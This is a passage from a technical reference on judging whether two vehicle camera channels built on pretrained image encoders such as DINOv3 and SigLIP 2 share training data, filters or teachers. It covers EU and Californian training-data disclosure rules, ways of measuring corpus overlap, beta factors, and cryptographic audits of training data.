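The 2026 paper describes how engineers started with seed pictures from curated collections, such as ImageNet-22k and Google Landmarks, and about 1.2 billion pictures from the web. An encoder already trained on ImageNet-22k converted each picture into a list of numbers. The engineers removed copies and kept the web pictures whose numbers closely matched those of a seed. A web picture of a person lying on a road therefore had a good chance of entering the corpus only if its numbers were close to those of a seed.

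In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) started with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts. For the largest part of the corpus, they used DINOv2 to turn the pictures into numbers and grouped similar ones into 200 million small clusters. They merged these in stages into 25,000 large clusters, then drew a balanced sample of 1.689 billion pictures, about one in ten. Balancing stops common subjects from crowding out rare ones, but only for subjects that DINOv2 can tell apart.

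An even split would take about 68,000 pictures from each large cluster. Suppose one cluster holds 50 million pictures of wet roads, and 10,000 of them show a person lying there. If DINOv2 puts those 10,000 in separate small clusters, the sampler will keep a large share of them. If DINOv2 scatters them among the empty roads, the sampler will keep about 1 in 740, or 14 pictures. The numbers are invented apart from the cluster count and the sample size, but the example shows how DINOv2 could pass on a blind spot to DINOv3 without sharing any weights.

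Selection can make a large difference to accuracy. Siméoni and colleagues trained test models on the raw Instagram pictures and on selections from them. On a test of recognising plant and animal species, accuracy was 70.1% with the raw pictures, 81.3% with the clustered selection and 87.0% with the final mixture, which also included public datasets. On ObjectNet, a test with household objects, accuracy ranged only from 70.3% to 72.8%. The study included no comparable test with pedestrians.

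Smaller models have another common source. A vehicle's computer has limited capacity, so teams A and B would probably choose small encoders. Siméoni and colleagues trained theirs to imitate the largest DINOv3 model. If team A took a small vision transformer and team B took a convolutional network from the same family, the two encoders would share a teacher despite their different designs.

*SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a less direct method, used for its smallest models. In a final round of training, a larger SigLIP 2 model, which had just had extra training on a curated dataset, helped to score candidate examples by how much the small model could learn from them. The small model trained on only the highest-scoring half or quarter. A list of WebLI's pictures would therefore not show which ones shaped the small model most.

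### Trying to answer the question from the papers

Suppose team A chose DINOv3 and team B chose SigLIP 2. Competing companies trained these models by different methods, but their pretraining corpora may still overlap.

Siméoni and colleagues name Instagram as the source of DINOv3's 1.689 billion sampled pictures. Tschannen and colleagues name WebLI, which has 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts (the short descriptions that web authors attach to pictures) in 109 languages. They report that 90% of the training pairs came from English web pages. Neither paper lists the pictures, and the description of WebLI doesn't list the websites. If Google collected no Instagram pictures and no copies of them from other sites, WebLI might share nothing with DINOv3's sample. If it collected all the sampled pictures, they would make up 17% of WebLI. The published figures are consistent with both cases,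 so they can't be used to determine how much the datasets overlap.

An overlap is easier to establish for DINOv2 and DINOv3, because both corpora contain ImageNet pictures. *DINOv2* (2023) reports that ImageNet-22k has about 14 million pictures, so it could account for a tenth of DINOv2's corpus. The best-known part of ImageNet, with about 1.3 million pictures, makes up less than 1 in 1,000 of the pictures in DINOv3's corpus, but Siméoni and colleagues gave those pictures 10% of the training batches. An auditor who only counted shared files would greatly underestimate their influence.

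An assessor could calculate how much training data Franca shares with an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION, because both lists are available. Franca's two larger models were trained on 599 million pictures from a cleaned-up version of LAION's two-billion-picture collection, and an OpenCLIP model trained on that collection probably used most of the same pictures. MetaCLIP and Web-SSL are just as easy to judge, since *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (2025) states that Web-SSL was trained on MetaCLIP's data, from 15 snapshots of Common Crawl. For these pairs, disclosure lets the assessor reject a claim of separate data.

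Partial disclosure also lets a developer keep known training images out of the joint-miss test. For example, DINOv3's corpus includes Mapillary Street-level Sequences, a public collection of street images, and Franca's two smaller models had extra training on KITTI, a public collection of driving scenes.

### The public summary under the EU AI Act

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of the models' training content. Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, but providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when it took effect. The Commission's AI Office began enforcement on 2 August 2026 and can impose fines of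 up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The level of detail depends on where the data came from:

- **Public datasets:** The provider names and links each large one. "Large" means more than 3% of all the public data of that type used in training.
- **Scraped websites:** The provider lists the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer.
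- **Licensed data:** The provider states only whether it has such licences and whether they cover text, images, video or audio.
- **Other private datasets:** The provider names them only if their use is publicly known, and otherwise describes them in general terms.
- **User data:** The provider states whether it used any and describes the services that collected it.

The provider gives the total number of pictures by ticking one of three boxes: under 1 million, 1 million to 1 billion, or over 1 billion. It doesn't have to disclose the proportions of its data mixture.

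Under the 3% rule, suppliers might not have to disclose the overlap that the DINO papers show. If a supplier trained on a billion pictures from public datasets, ImageNet-22k's 14 million would be only 1.4% of them, and the supplier wouldn't have to name it. Two suppliers could both use ImageNet and follow the rules without mentioning it in their published summaries.

If Meta and Google both completed the form for DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, Meta would describe Instagram as a source of user data, and Google would list WebLI's largest websites. If Instagram were on Google's list, the assessor would have good reason to suspect overlap. If it weren't, Instagram could still be among the unlisted 90% of domains, or listed sites could hold copies of its pictures. The Commission also recommends that providers answer questions about unlisted domains, but this is voluntary and mainly meant for copyright holders.

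The form is more useful for tracing a model's ancestry. A provider that modified another general-purpose model has to name it, and one that trained on another model's outputs has to name that model if it is on the market. But providers don't have to name models that only clean or enrich data, for instance by captioning pictures, or explain how they selected data to improve their model. DINOv2's role in sorting the Instagram pictures could therefore go unmentioned.

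Providers must also give technical documentation to companies that build the model into their own products. It covers the type and origin of the training data and how the provider curated it, so teams A and B might learn more from it than from the public summary. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that open-source models may be exempt from some of the Act's duties, including this one. Teams that download a free backbone may therefore have only the summary.

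### California's Assembly Bill 2013

The State of California's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) requires developers of generative AI released since 1 January 2022 to post a high-level summary of their training datasets online. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The summary has twelve items, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points (a general range is enough), the collection period, whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and whether it used synthetic data.

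California's AB 2013 exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or the operation of aircraft in US airspace, and national security systems that only federal bodies can use, but it has no such exemption for cars. According to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, the law specifies no penalties and does not define "high-level summary".

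The table compares what the two laws would tell an assessor about each way in which backbones can share a past.

| Possible link | EU summary | California's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Same weights | Name of any general-purpose model that the provider modified | Not required |
| Overlapping pictures | Large public datasets and main websites, but no individual pictures | Sources or owners of the datasets |
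| Same filtering or captioning model | Not required | Whether and why the developer processed the data, but not with which model |
| Same teacher | Name of the teacher if it is on the market, otherwise a description | Whether the developer used synthetic data |
| Same gap | General types of content | General characteristics of the data |

### Whether an image encoder is covered

The laws probably don't apply to the backbones that teams A and B use, in which case none of this helps them. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. An image encoder generates only lists of numbers, so it probably doesn't qualify.

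The largest DINOv3 seems to meet the first condition. It has 6.7 billion weights and trained for a million steps on 3.7 million tokens (here, small patches of pictures) per step. With the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token, that makes

6 × 6.7 billion × 3.7 million × 1 million ≈ 1.5 × 10²³

SigLIP 2 comes closer to the second condition. Tschannen and colleagues attached a decoder during training to generate captions but left it out of the release, so the file that team B downloads can't generate text.

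These conditions are only indicative. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that a model that doesn't meet them may still qualify if it shows "significant generality", which the guidelines don't define. Siméoni and colleagues present DINOv3 as a universal visual encoder that works across many tasks without further training, which a regulator could cite as evidence of generality. But a developer would be unwise to base a safety case on that reading.

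California's definition leads to much the same result. It covers AI that can generate synthetic content, such as text or images, that emulates its training data. An encoder's numerical output and a braking command hardly fit that description.

A vision-language model that answers questions about pictures generates text, so both laws could cover it. If team B built its channel on such a model, the team could expect a summary covering every stage of training. But the model's provider may have started from another company's image encoder. Providers are asked to name any general-purpose models they modified on the EU form, but if the encoder doesn't count as one, its name and training corpus may be missing from the summary.

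### Transparency scores and bills of materials

Voluntary disclosure isn't making up for this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score of major AI developers fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. They were most secretive about training data and computing power. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index, because the researchers made several of the 100 indicators stricter and added companies, as Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains. The index also rates companies rather than individual image encoders, and a company can disclose more about one model than another.

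A bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product, could make it easier to compare what suppliers disclose. SPDX and CycloneDX, two widely used formats, have fields for AI models and their datasets. Team B could enter SigLIP 2 as the model and WebLI as its dataset. An assessor's software could then flag any other channel whose bill of materials lists WebLI, but it couldn't compare WebLI with a differently named corpus unless the suppliers had released both.

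### Trade secrets and the replies

xAI, which makes the Grok models, has given the clearest statement of a supplier's reasons for not disclosing its training data. It sued California over the state's training data law in December 2025, arguing that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to the complaint quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). In a later motion, described in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026), xAI added that developers spend a lot of time and money finding good data, and that the law is too vague and takes this value without compensation.

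The argument has some force for image encoders. Siméoni and colleagues' experiments show how much careful image selection can improve a model, so a competitor could benefit from knowing exactly which images they kept. But they published their method in detail, down to the number of clusters, so Meta was able to explain how it built the corpus without releasing the images.

So far xAI has not persuaded the courts. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, criticising the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. The appeal judges also seemed sceptical at a hearing on 18 November, according to Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. They had published no decision by 28 November, as Popular AI (2026) noted in *Can California force AI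 companies to reveal their training data?*

Suppliers may have other motives for withholding details. The EU summary is partly meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights, so a supplier that fears lawsuits has a reason to reveal as little as possible. A full list of pictures could also expose the people in them, or show an attacker which web pages to tamper with before the next round of training. These concerns apply mostly to lists of individual items, and are much weaker reasons for refusing to name a teacher or filtering model.

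Supporters of disclosure reply that secrecy also does harm. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, point to researchers who found child sexual abuse material in a widely used training dataset, which they could find only because the dataset was open to inspection. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a campaign page supporting the law, objects that xAI is claiming other people's data as its own secret, and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are already working to comply.

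Whitmer and Rashkovich also argue that the law threatens no real secrets because it requires only general descriptions, like the ingredient list on a food label. This is a good answer to xAI, but such general descriptions are of little help to an assessor, since two backbones both described as trained on "photographs from public websites" could share all of their pictures or none.

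## What disclosure an independence argument would need

An assessor needs more than a general description of each corpus to check whether two backbones share weights, pictures, an upstream model or a gap. The table lists seven fields that teams A and B could ask their suppliers to fill in.

| Field | What the supplier states | What an assessor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight lineage | Every model that supplied starting weights or merged weights, with checksums | Whether both backbones descend from the same weights |
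| Data sources | Each source with its version, crawl dates, number of pictures and share of the training batches | Whether the corpora overlap |
| Filtering | Each rule and threshold, the model that applied it, and how much it removed | Whether one model shaped both corpora |
| Captions, labels and teachers | Every model that wrote captions or labels, or whose outputs the backbone learned to imitate | Whether both backbones learned from the same model |
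| Known gaps | The number of pictures for each of a list of scenes | Whether both corpora lack the same scenes |
| Benchmark data removed | The test collections that the supplier removed, and how it found copies | Whether the developer can safely test with those collections |
| Changes | Notice when a new version changes any of the above | Whether the other six answers still hold |

### What the fields have to contain

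A supplier would find it hard to falsify the first field, because an assessor can check it by comparing the weights in the two downloaded files. Teacher models need a separate field because comparing weights doesn't reveal them.

Disclosure would need to give the version of each data source and the date it was downloaded, because a name alone is too vague. Common Crawl publishes a new snapshot of the web about once a month, according to *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), so two suppliers who both name it may have used snapshots taken years apart. LAION-5B contained about 5.85 billion pairs of pictures and texts. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), LAION later released a cleaned version with about 5.5 billion, after the discovery of links to suspected child abuse material. LAION also distributes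 web addresses instead of pictures, so two suppliers who downloaded the pictures from the same list in different years may have received different ones.

A supplier can count its training pictures even if it hasn't noticed which kinds are missing. According to *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), OpenAI built CLIP's corpus of about 400 million image-text pairs by searching for pairs whose text matched one of roughly 500,000 queries. It kept up to 20,000 pairs for each query, and the average was about 800. Publishing the count for every query would give a useful list of gaps without revealing any pictures. For example, there might be 20,000 pairs for "wheelchair" but only 12 for "person lying on road". The counts would still leave out pictures of a person lying on a road if their captions didn't mention it.

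The benchmark field concerns the joint-miss test, not shared ancestry. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) reports that the builders of DataComp, another open collection of captioned web pictures, removed possible copies of chosen test sets. If both suppliers had done this for a public set of street scenes, the developer could test the cameras on it with less risk that a backbone had been trained on its pictures, though fresh footage would still be safer.

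A downloaded file never changes, so notice of changes matters mainly when a developer adopts a new version. It also matters when a supplier finds a fault in an old corpus. For example, if a filter had wrongly removed most night scenes, the developer would want to know even though the vehicle's software hadn't changed.

### LAION's dependence on CLIP

Publishing a corpus answers most of these questions, but an open corpus can depend on a model whose own training data is secret. The papers on LAION's two main collections both describe this. The first is Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*. The procedure was roughly as follows:

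1. Find every picture in Common Crawl that has an alt-text.
2. Drop pairs with very short texts or very small picture files.
3. Use OpenAI's CLIP to turn the picture into one list of numbers, u, and the text into another, v.
4. Calculate how closely the two lists point in the same direction.
5. Drop the pair if the result is below a threshold.

The measure in step 4 is the cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

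Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The threshold was 0.3 for LAION-400M. For LAION-5B it was 0.28 for English texts and 0.26 for the rest, which the builders scored with a multilingual version of CLIP. This step removed about 90% of some 50 billion candidates.

Suppose a web page has a picture of a man lying on a wet road, with accurate alt-text. If CLIP never learned to recognise such a scene, it might give the pair a score of 0.2, and the filter would drop it. The picture would then be missing from LAION, so no encoder trained on LAION would learn from it, whoever trained the encoder. Anyone can download CLIP and repeat the filtering, so an assessor can see what the filter removed, but can't trace a bad score to the undisclosed training pictures that caused it.

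Hong and colleagues repeated the filtering on 12.8 million pairs from DataComp's unfiltered pool, keeping the 30% with the highest scores. In a sample of these, 48% of the pairs with English text passed. Among about 11,000 pictures with a single face, pictures of men outnumbered pictures of women by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards. Pictures of older women passed less often than pictures of older men.

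Software estimated the sex and age of the people in the pictures, so these figures are rough. They also don't show that an encoder trained on the filtered pictures is worse at recognising older women. But they give the developer a specific group of pedestrians to test the system on. LAION-400M, LAION-5B and DataComp-1B were all filtered with the same model, CLIP, so teams A and B could choose backbones trained on two different open corpora and still both depend on CLIP's filtering.

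### Computing the overlap

An auditor with access to both corpora can compare them in three ways. The simplest is to compare hashes, which are short codes computed from files. Identical files have the same hash, and different files almost never do. At 32 bytes each, the hashes of 10 billion pictures take up 320 gigabytes, which fits on one disk. But changing a single pixel changes the hash, so this method misses cropped and recompressed copies.

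To find near-duplicates, the auditor needs a code that changes only slightly when the picture does. One method shrinks each picture to an 8 × 8 grid and records whether each square is brighter than average. The auditor counts two pictures as near-duplicates if their codes differ in, say, at most 6 of the 64 positions. Comparing the outputs of an image encoder would probably catch more cropped copies, but the result would depend on another pretrained model.

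The third comparison ignores individual pictures and looks at where they came from. Suppose supplier A has 1,000 pictures and supplier B has 2,000.

| Comparison | What the auditor finds | Share of A's corpus | Share of B's corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact hashes | 50 identical pictures | 5% | 2.5% |
| Hashes and near-duplicates | 200 matching pictures | 20% | 10% |
| Sources | 600 of A's pictures and 1,000 of B's come from the same photo website | 60% | 50% |

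The overlap ranges from 2.5% to 60%, depending on the method and on whose corpus the auditor uses as the denominator. A supplier who reports an overlap therefore has to state both the method and the denominator.

Duplicates within a corpus also distort the figure. LAION-400M's builders removed duplicates by web address and alt-text, so copies of a picture at different addresses can remain. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate pictures in LAION-5B, or about 12%. The auditor should remove such duplicates first, then weight each picture by how often training used it. Otherwise a small but heavily used collection, such as ImageNet in DINOv3's training, would barely affect the figure.

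### From overlap to a beta factor

There is no accepted formula for turning corpus overlap into a beta factor. One can get part of the way by extending the calculation that Cohen and colleagues make for a group missing from a shared sample. Suppose each corpus is a random sample of N pictures and the two have a fraction s of them in common. Together they hold (2 − s)N different pictures. If a scene makes up a fraction p of all pictures, the chance that both corpora lack it is

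(1 − p)^((2 − s)N)

In the earlier example, each corpus has 100,000 pictures and the scene appears in 1 picture in 100,000. If the corpora overlap by 30%, the chance that both lack the scene is 18%, compared with 14% if they are separate and 37% if they are identical.

This is not enough to estimate a beta factor. The developer would also need to know how often an encoder trained without a scene fails to recognise it, how often that weakness survives fine-tuning in both channels, and how often the vehicle meets the scene. Random sampling is also a poor assumption, because the same filter could remove a scene from both corpora even if they had no overlap. Two pairs of channels whose corpora overlap equally can therefore have very different beta factors.

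Among recent attempts, Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, come closest. They model an AI system and an AI auditor that checks it. Each component the two share, such as a base model or a set of tools, makes both miss a fault with some probability γ. For two shared components, the probability of a common miss is

γ = 1 − (1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂)

and the beta factor is γ divided by the miss rate of one party. Suppose a shared corpus makes both cameras miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000, and a shared filter makes both miss 1 in 20,000. Then γ is about 0.00015. Since each camera misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000, the beta factor is 0.15 and the joint miss rate is about 1 in 6,600.

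The two starting probabilities are invented, however, and the model gives no way to calculate them from an overlap. Ghanem and Al-Bander also assume theirs, such as a common share of 0.90 when the auditor belongs to the same model family. They point out that the model predicts no correlation between parties with nothing in common, although the same inputs may still be hard for both.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) applies a beta factor to groups of language-model agents, partly because agents with different base models typically have overlapping training data. The factor combines the effect of this overlap with the effects of other causes, such as a common prompt. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. It suggests overlapping training data as one of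 three explanations but doesn't measure the overlap.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) offers more evidence about lineage. Replacing one of two identical models with a different one made the pair's failures less associated in all six comparisons. It made no consistent difference whether the replacement came from the same vendor or another, though the experiment included only one of each.

A regression fitted to many pairs of AI models might eventually supply the missing formula. Kim and colleagues found that the characteristics they recorded for each pair of language models explained 34% to 62% of the variation in how often the two gave the same wrong answer. Researchers could repeat this analysis on open-data image models, with measured corpus overlap as one of the characteristics and joint misses as the outcome.

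Until then, a developer can at least calculate the joint miss rate for different beta factors. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), which is about redundant equipment in general, uses 5% for a realistic case, 20% for poorly separated components and 50% for a stressed case. For the two cameras, these values give joint miss rates of about 1 in 20,000, 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000. However, an overlap of 20% does not justify choosing a beta factor of 20%.

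### Comparing corpora that stay secret

Suppliers who refuse to publish their corpora could still let someone compare them. The most direct way is to give an auditor both corpora under a confidentiality agreement and have the auditor report only the overlap. The auditor could look for near-duplicates as well as exact copies, and could also count rare scenes.

Both suppliers would have to accept the same auditor. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, doubt that this is often possible. The auditor needs expert knowledge of training, strong security and access to trade secrets, and in many cases there is no candidate both sides trust. Secure hardware could reduce the problem. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes running audits inside a protected part of a processor that can prove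 to outsiders which test it ran. The parties then have to trust the hardware instead of the auditor's staff. Existing audits of this kind run safety benchmarks, so comparing two image corpora would be a new use.

Private set intersection lets two parties find out which items they both hold without revealing the others. *Towards Scalable Fuzzy PSI via Efficient Fuzzy Matching* (2026) lists contact discovery and checks for leaked passwords among the technique's uses. Some versions also hide the matching items and reveal only a result calculated from them, such as how many there are. An assessor needs only that number. *DP-PSI* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2022) reports that its method for exact matches scales to billions of items, so it could in principle compare the hashes of two image corpora.

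Near-duplicates are much harder. The obvious method compares every item on one side with every item on the other. For DINOv3's 1.689 billion sampled pictures and WebLI's 10 billion, that would take about 17 billion billion comparisons. *xDup* (2026) reports that one protocol needed 1.12 seconds and 47 megabytes of traffic to compare two sets of 256 items. Two sets of 32 items needed less than 1 megabyte, so making the sets eight times larger increased the traffic about 55 times. If traffic grows roughly with the square of the set size, two sets of a million items would need about 750 terabytes.

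*Efficient Fuzzy Private Set Intersection from Secret-shared OPRF* (2026) describes a faster protocol and reports results for 65,536 items on each side. Sampling the corpora down to this size wouldn't work, because even if WebLI contained all of DINOv3's sampled pictures, two random samples of 65,536 would share less than one picture on average.

Private set intersection also can't verify that the parties entered their real corpora. A supplier that wanted its backbone to look unrelated could leave pictures from popular websites out of the set it enters.

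In a third arrangement, the assessor sends the same questions to both suppliers, and each searches its own corpus and returns only counts. The assessor could ask how many pictures show someone on crutches, or how many come from a certain website. Such searches are feasible, since LAION published an index for finding similar pictures and a web page for searching LAION-400M by text or picture. Once a supplier has an index, each question takes little work to answer. Competing suppliers reveal nothing to each other, but the assessor has to trust their answers and learns little about how much the two corpora overlap.

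The assessor could partly check those answers with canaries, which are distinctive items placed in public sources before a crawl. Ghanem lists canaries among the tests for shared data. If a supplier's crawl covered a page containing a canary but the supplier denies having the item, the assessor has reason to ask whether a filter removed it.

### Proofs of training data

All three arrangements depend on the supplier presenting the corpus it really used. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose a way to check this:

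1. Before training, the supplier hashes every training example and combines the hashes into a random seed. The seed fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the examples, so changing one example changes the whole order.
2. During training, the supplier saves copies of the weights at regular intervals.
3. The verifier receives the data, the code and the saved weights. Models fit examples they have just seen unusually well, so the verifier checks whether each saved copy fits the examples that supposedly came just before it.
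4. The verifier repeats selected parts of the training and compares the resulting weights.

When run on 1% of the data, the checks on fit and order take about 1.3% as much compute as the original training, and repeating parts of the training adds to that. Choi and colleagues tested the method only on language models, mainly a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, and expect it may need changes for image models that go over their data many times.

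The method has two drawbacks for the cameras. A supplier has to fix the seed before training, so it can't produce the full proof for a backbone that teams have already downloaded. The checks also miss small additions. The verifier would probably not notice if a supplier slipped 30,000 pictures from a test set into a corpus of a billion, because they would make up only 0.003% of it.

The verifier also sees all the training records. According to *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), commercial concerns would probably make developers reluctant to reveal such records, including the weights. If anyone can download the backbone, its final weights are already public, but the data and intermediate weights are still secret.

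Waiwitlikhit and colleagues avoid this with zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. In their system, ZkAudit, the supplier first publishes codes that commit it to one dataset and one set of weights, with a proof that training on that dataset produced those weights. An assessor can later submit a question about the data, and the supplier returns the answer with a proof that it is correct. The assessor has to trust only the cryptography, not the supplier or an auditor. However, the supplier has to reveal the model's design.

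Using ZkAudit on a small image classifier cost as little as $108, but proving a training step on a single picture took at least 47.5 seconds. At that speed, one pass over DINOv3's 1.689 billion pictures would take about 2,500 years of computing, and the largest DINOv3 model is far bigger than the classifier tested.

Later work hasn't removed this obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, still describes proofs of training as much harder than proofs about a finished model's output. *ZKPROV* (2025) considers proofs of training generally unscalable for large language models and instead proves which dataset a model was trained on, without proving each training step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proves only the training of small additions to a model. In its scheme, the supplier also commits to a list of data sources, preparation code and rules for what may enter the corpus,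 which resembles the second and third fields of the disclosure.

| Method | Who has to be trusted | Cost | Does it work between competing suppliers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor under confidentiality | The auditor, or the hardware maker if the audit runs in secure hardware | Expert staff and strong security | Yes, if both accept the same auditor |
| Private set intersection | Each supplier, to enter its real corpus | Feasible for exact copies, prohibitive for near-duplicates in full corpora | Yes, for identical files |
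| Supplier-run queries | Each supplier, to answer truthfully | Low once the supplier has an index | Yes for gaps and sources, hardly for overlap |
| Proof checked by a verifier | The verifier, to keep the data secret | About 1.3% of training, plus any repeated training | Only for each corpus separately |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody, if the cryptography is sound | $108 for a small classifier, impractical for a large backbone | Only for each corpus separately, unless combined with private set intersection |

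For existing backbones, the most realistic choice seems to be either an auditor who accepts some risk of incomplete data or a set of supplier-run counts.

### When both corpora come from the same crawl

A developer who obtains all this information may only learn that the two channels are related. LAION, MetaCLIP's data and Web-SSL's data all come from Common Crawl, and suppliers of secret corpora probably use many of the same websites. If disclosure would nearly always show that the channels are dependent, suppliers may reasonably ask why they should disclose their data.

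An independence argument also needs the filtering field, because the name of the crawl doesn't show how closely two corpora are related. LAION-5B's filter kept about a tenth of its candidates. If two suppliers each picked a tenth of the same candidates at random, they would share about 10% of their pictures, but if both used the same filter and threshold, they would share nearly all of them.

Even confirmed dependence helps the developer choose what to test. Suppose the developer can stage only ten kinds of rare scene, 300 times each, out of 100 kinds its engineers consider plausible, and both channels are weak on five of the 100. If the engineers pick ten at random, they will find half a weakness on average. If the suppliers' counts place four of the five among the ten rarest scenes in both corpora, the engineers can test those ten and find four. The teams can then collect footage of those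 four scenes, and experiments on fine-tuning suggest that a modest number of extra pictures is often enough to correct a weakness.

Disclosure improves the tests but doesn't replace them. The counts don't help with a scene that nobody thought to ask about, and a scene can be common in a corpus and still be hard for the encoder.

Assessors also have to avoid rewarding secrecy. If they gave less credit to a pair known to share a crawl than to a pair with undisclosed data, suppliers would do better to publish nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander have a suitable rule, "unknown is not independent". An assessor who follows it would never give an undisclosed pair more credit than an otherwise similar pair that is known to share a source.

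### Free weights without a contract

Teams A and B downloaded their backbones for free and have no supply contract, so neither supplier is contractually required to answer their questions. The EU's AI Act requires suppliers to give documentation to companies that build on their models, but this duty may not cover free models.

Suppliers may even have advised against such uses. Hong and colleagues note that OpenAI's documentation for CLIP treats any deployed use, commercial or not, as out of scope. Schuhmann and colleagues recommend LAION-5B in its current form only for academic research, and advise against deploying models trained on it without first studying them carefully.

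The developer has the most influence before it chooses a backbone. Team A could use one trained on LAION, and team B one trained on MetaCLIP's data. Both corpora come from Common Crawl, but LAION filtered it with CLIP's scores, while MetaCLIP reconstructed CLIP's search queries. An assessor could search LAION's list directly but would have to rebuild MetaCLIP's corpus from Common Crawl, because no ready-made copy exists. The developer would also have fewer backbones to choose from, possibly excluding the best encoder for pedestrians.

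A developer who needs a particular closed backbone could offer to pay for a supported version and write the seven fields into the contract. One carmaker may be too small a customer to interest Meta or Google, so several could ask together, using a common form that the supplier fills in once. Assessors could add pressure by giving more credit to channel pairs with complete forms. If a supplier still refuses, the developer can still compare the two sets of weights and test the finished channels on fresh footage.

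### What the developer could claim at each level

The table applies these levels of disclosure to the two cameras, using this reference's own reasoning rather than a standard. It assumes that the two channels have passed a test on 30,000 fresh pedestrians without a joint miss. That result supports a joint miss rate below 1 in 10,000, whatever the suppliers disclose. More disclosure lets the developer claim more about shared causes, but no level of disclosure justifies multiplying the two miss rates.

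| Disclosure | Strongest claim it supports | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | The joint miss rate is below 1 in 10,000 in conditions like those of the test | Whether the backbones share a teacher, a filter or pictures; a comparison of the weights, if the assessor hasn't made one |
| Lineage only | The same rate, and the backbones have no parent model in common | The sources, filters, teachers and gaps behind each backbone |
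| Source list, including filters and teachers | The same rate, and the developer has staged the rare scenes that the shared sources and filters make suspect | How many pictures the corpora share, and whether the lists are complete |
| Audited overlap | The same rate, and the corpora share no more than a stated percentage of pictures by a stated method | A way to turn that percentage into joint misses; gaps that corpora can share without sharing pictures |
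| Open corpus for both backbones | The same rate, and the developer has counted listed rare scenes in both corpora and staged those that are scarce in both | The training data of closed models such as CLIP that filtered the corpora; joint misses in scenes that nobody listed |
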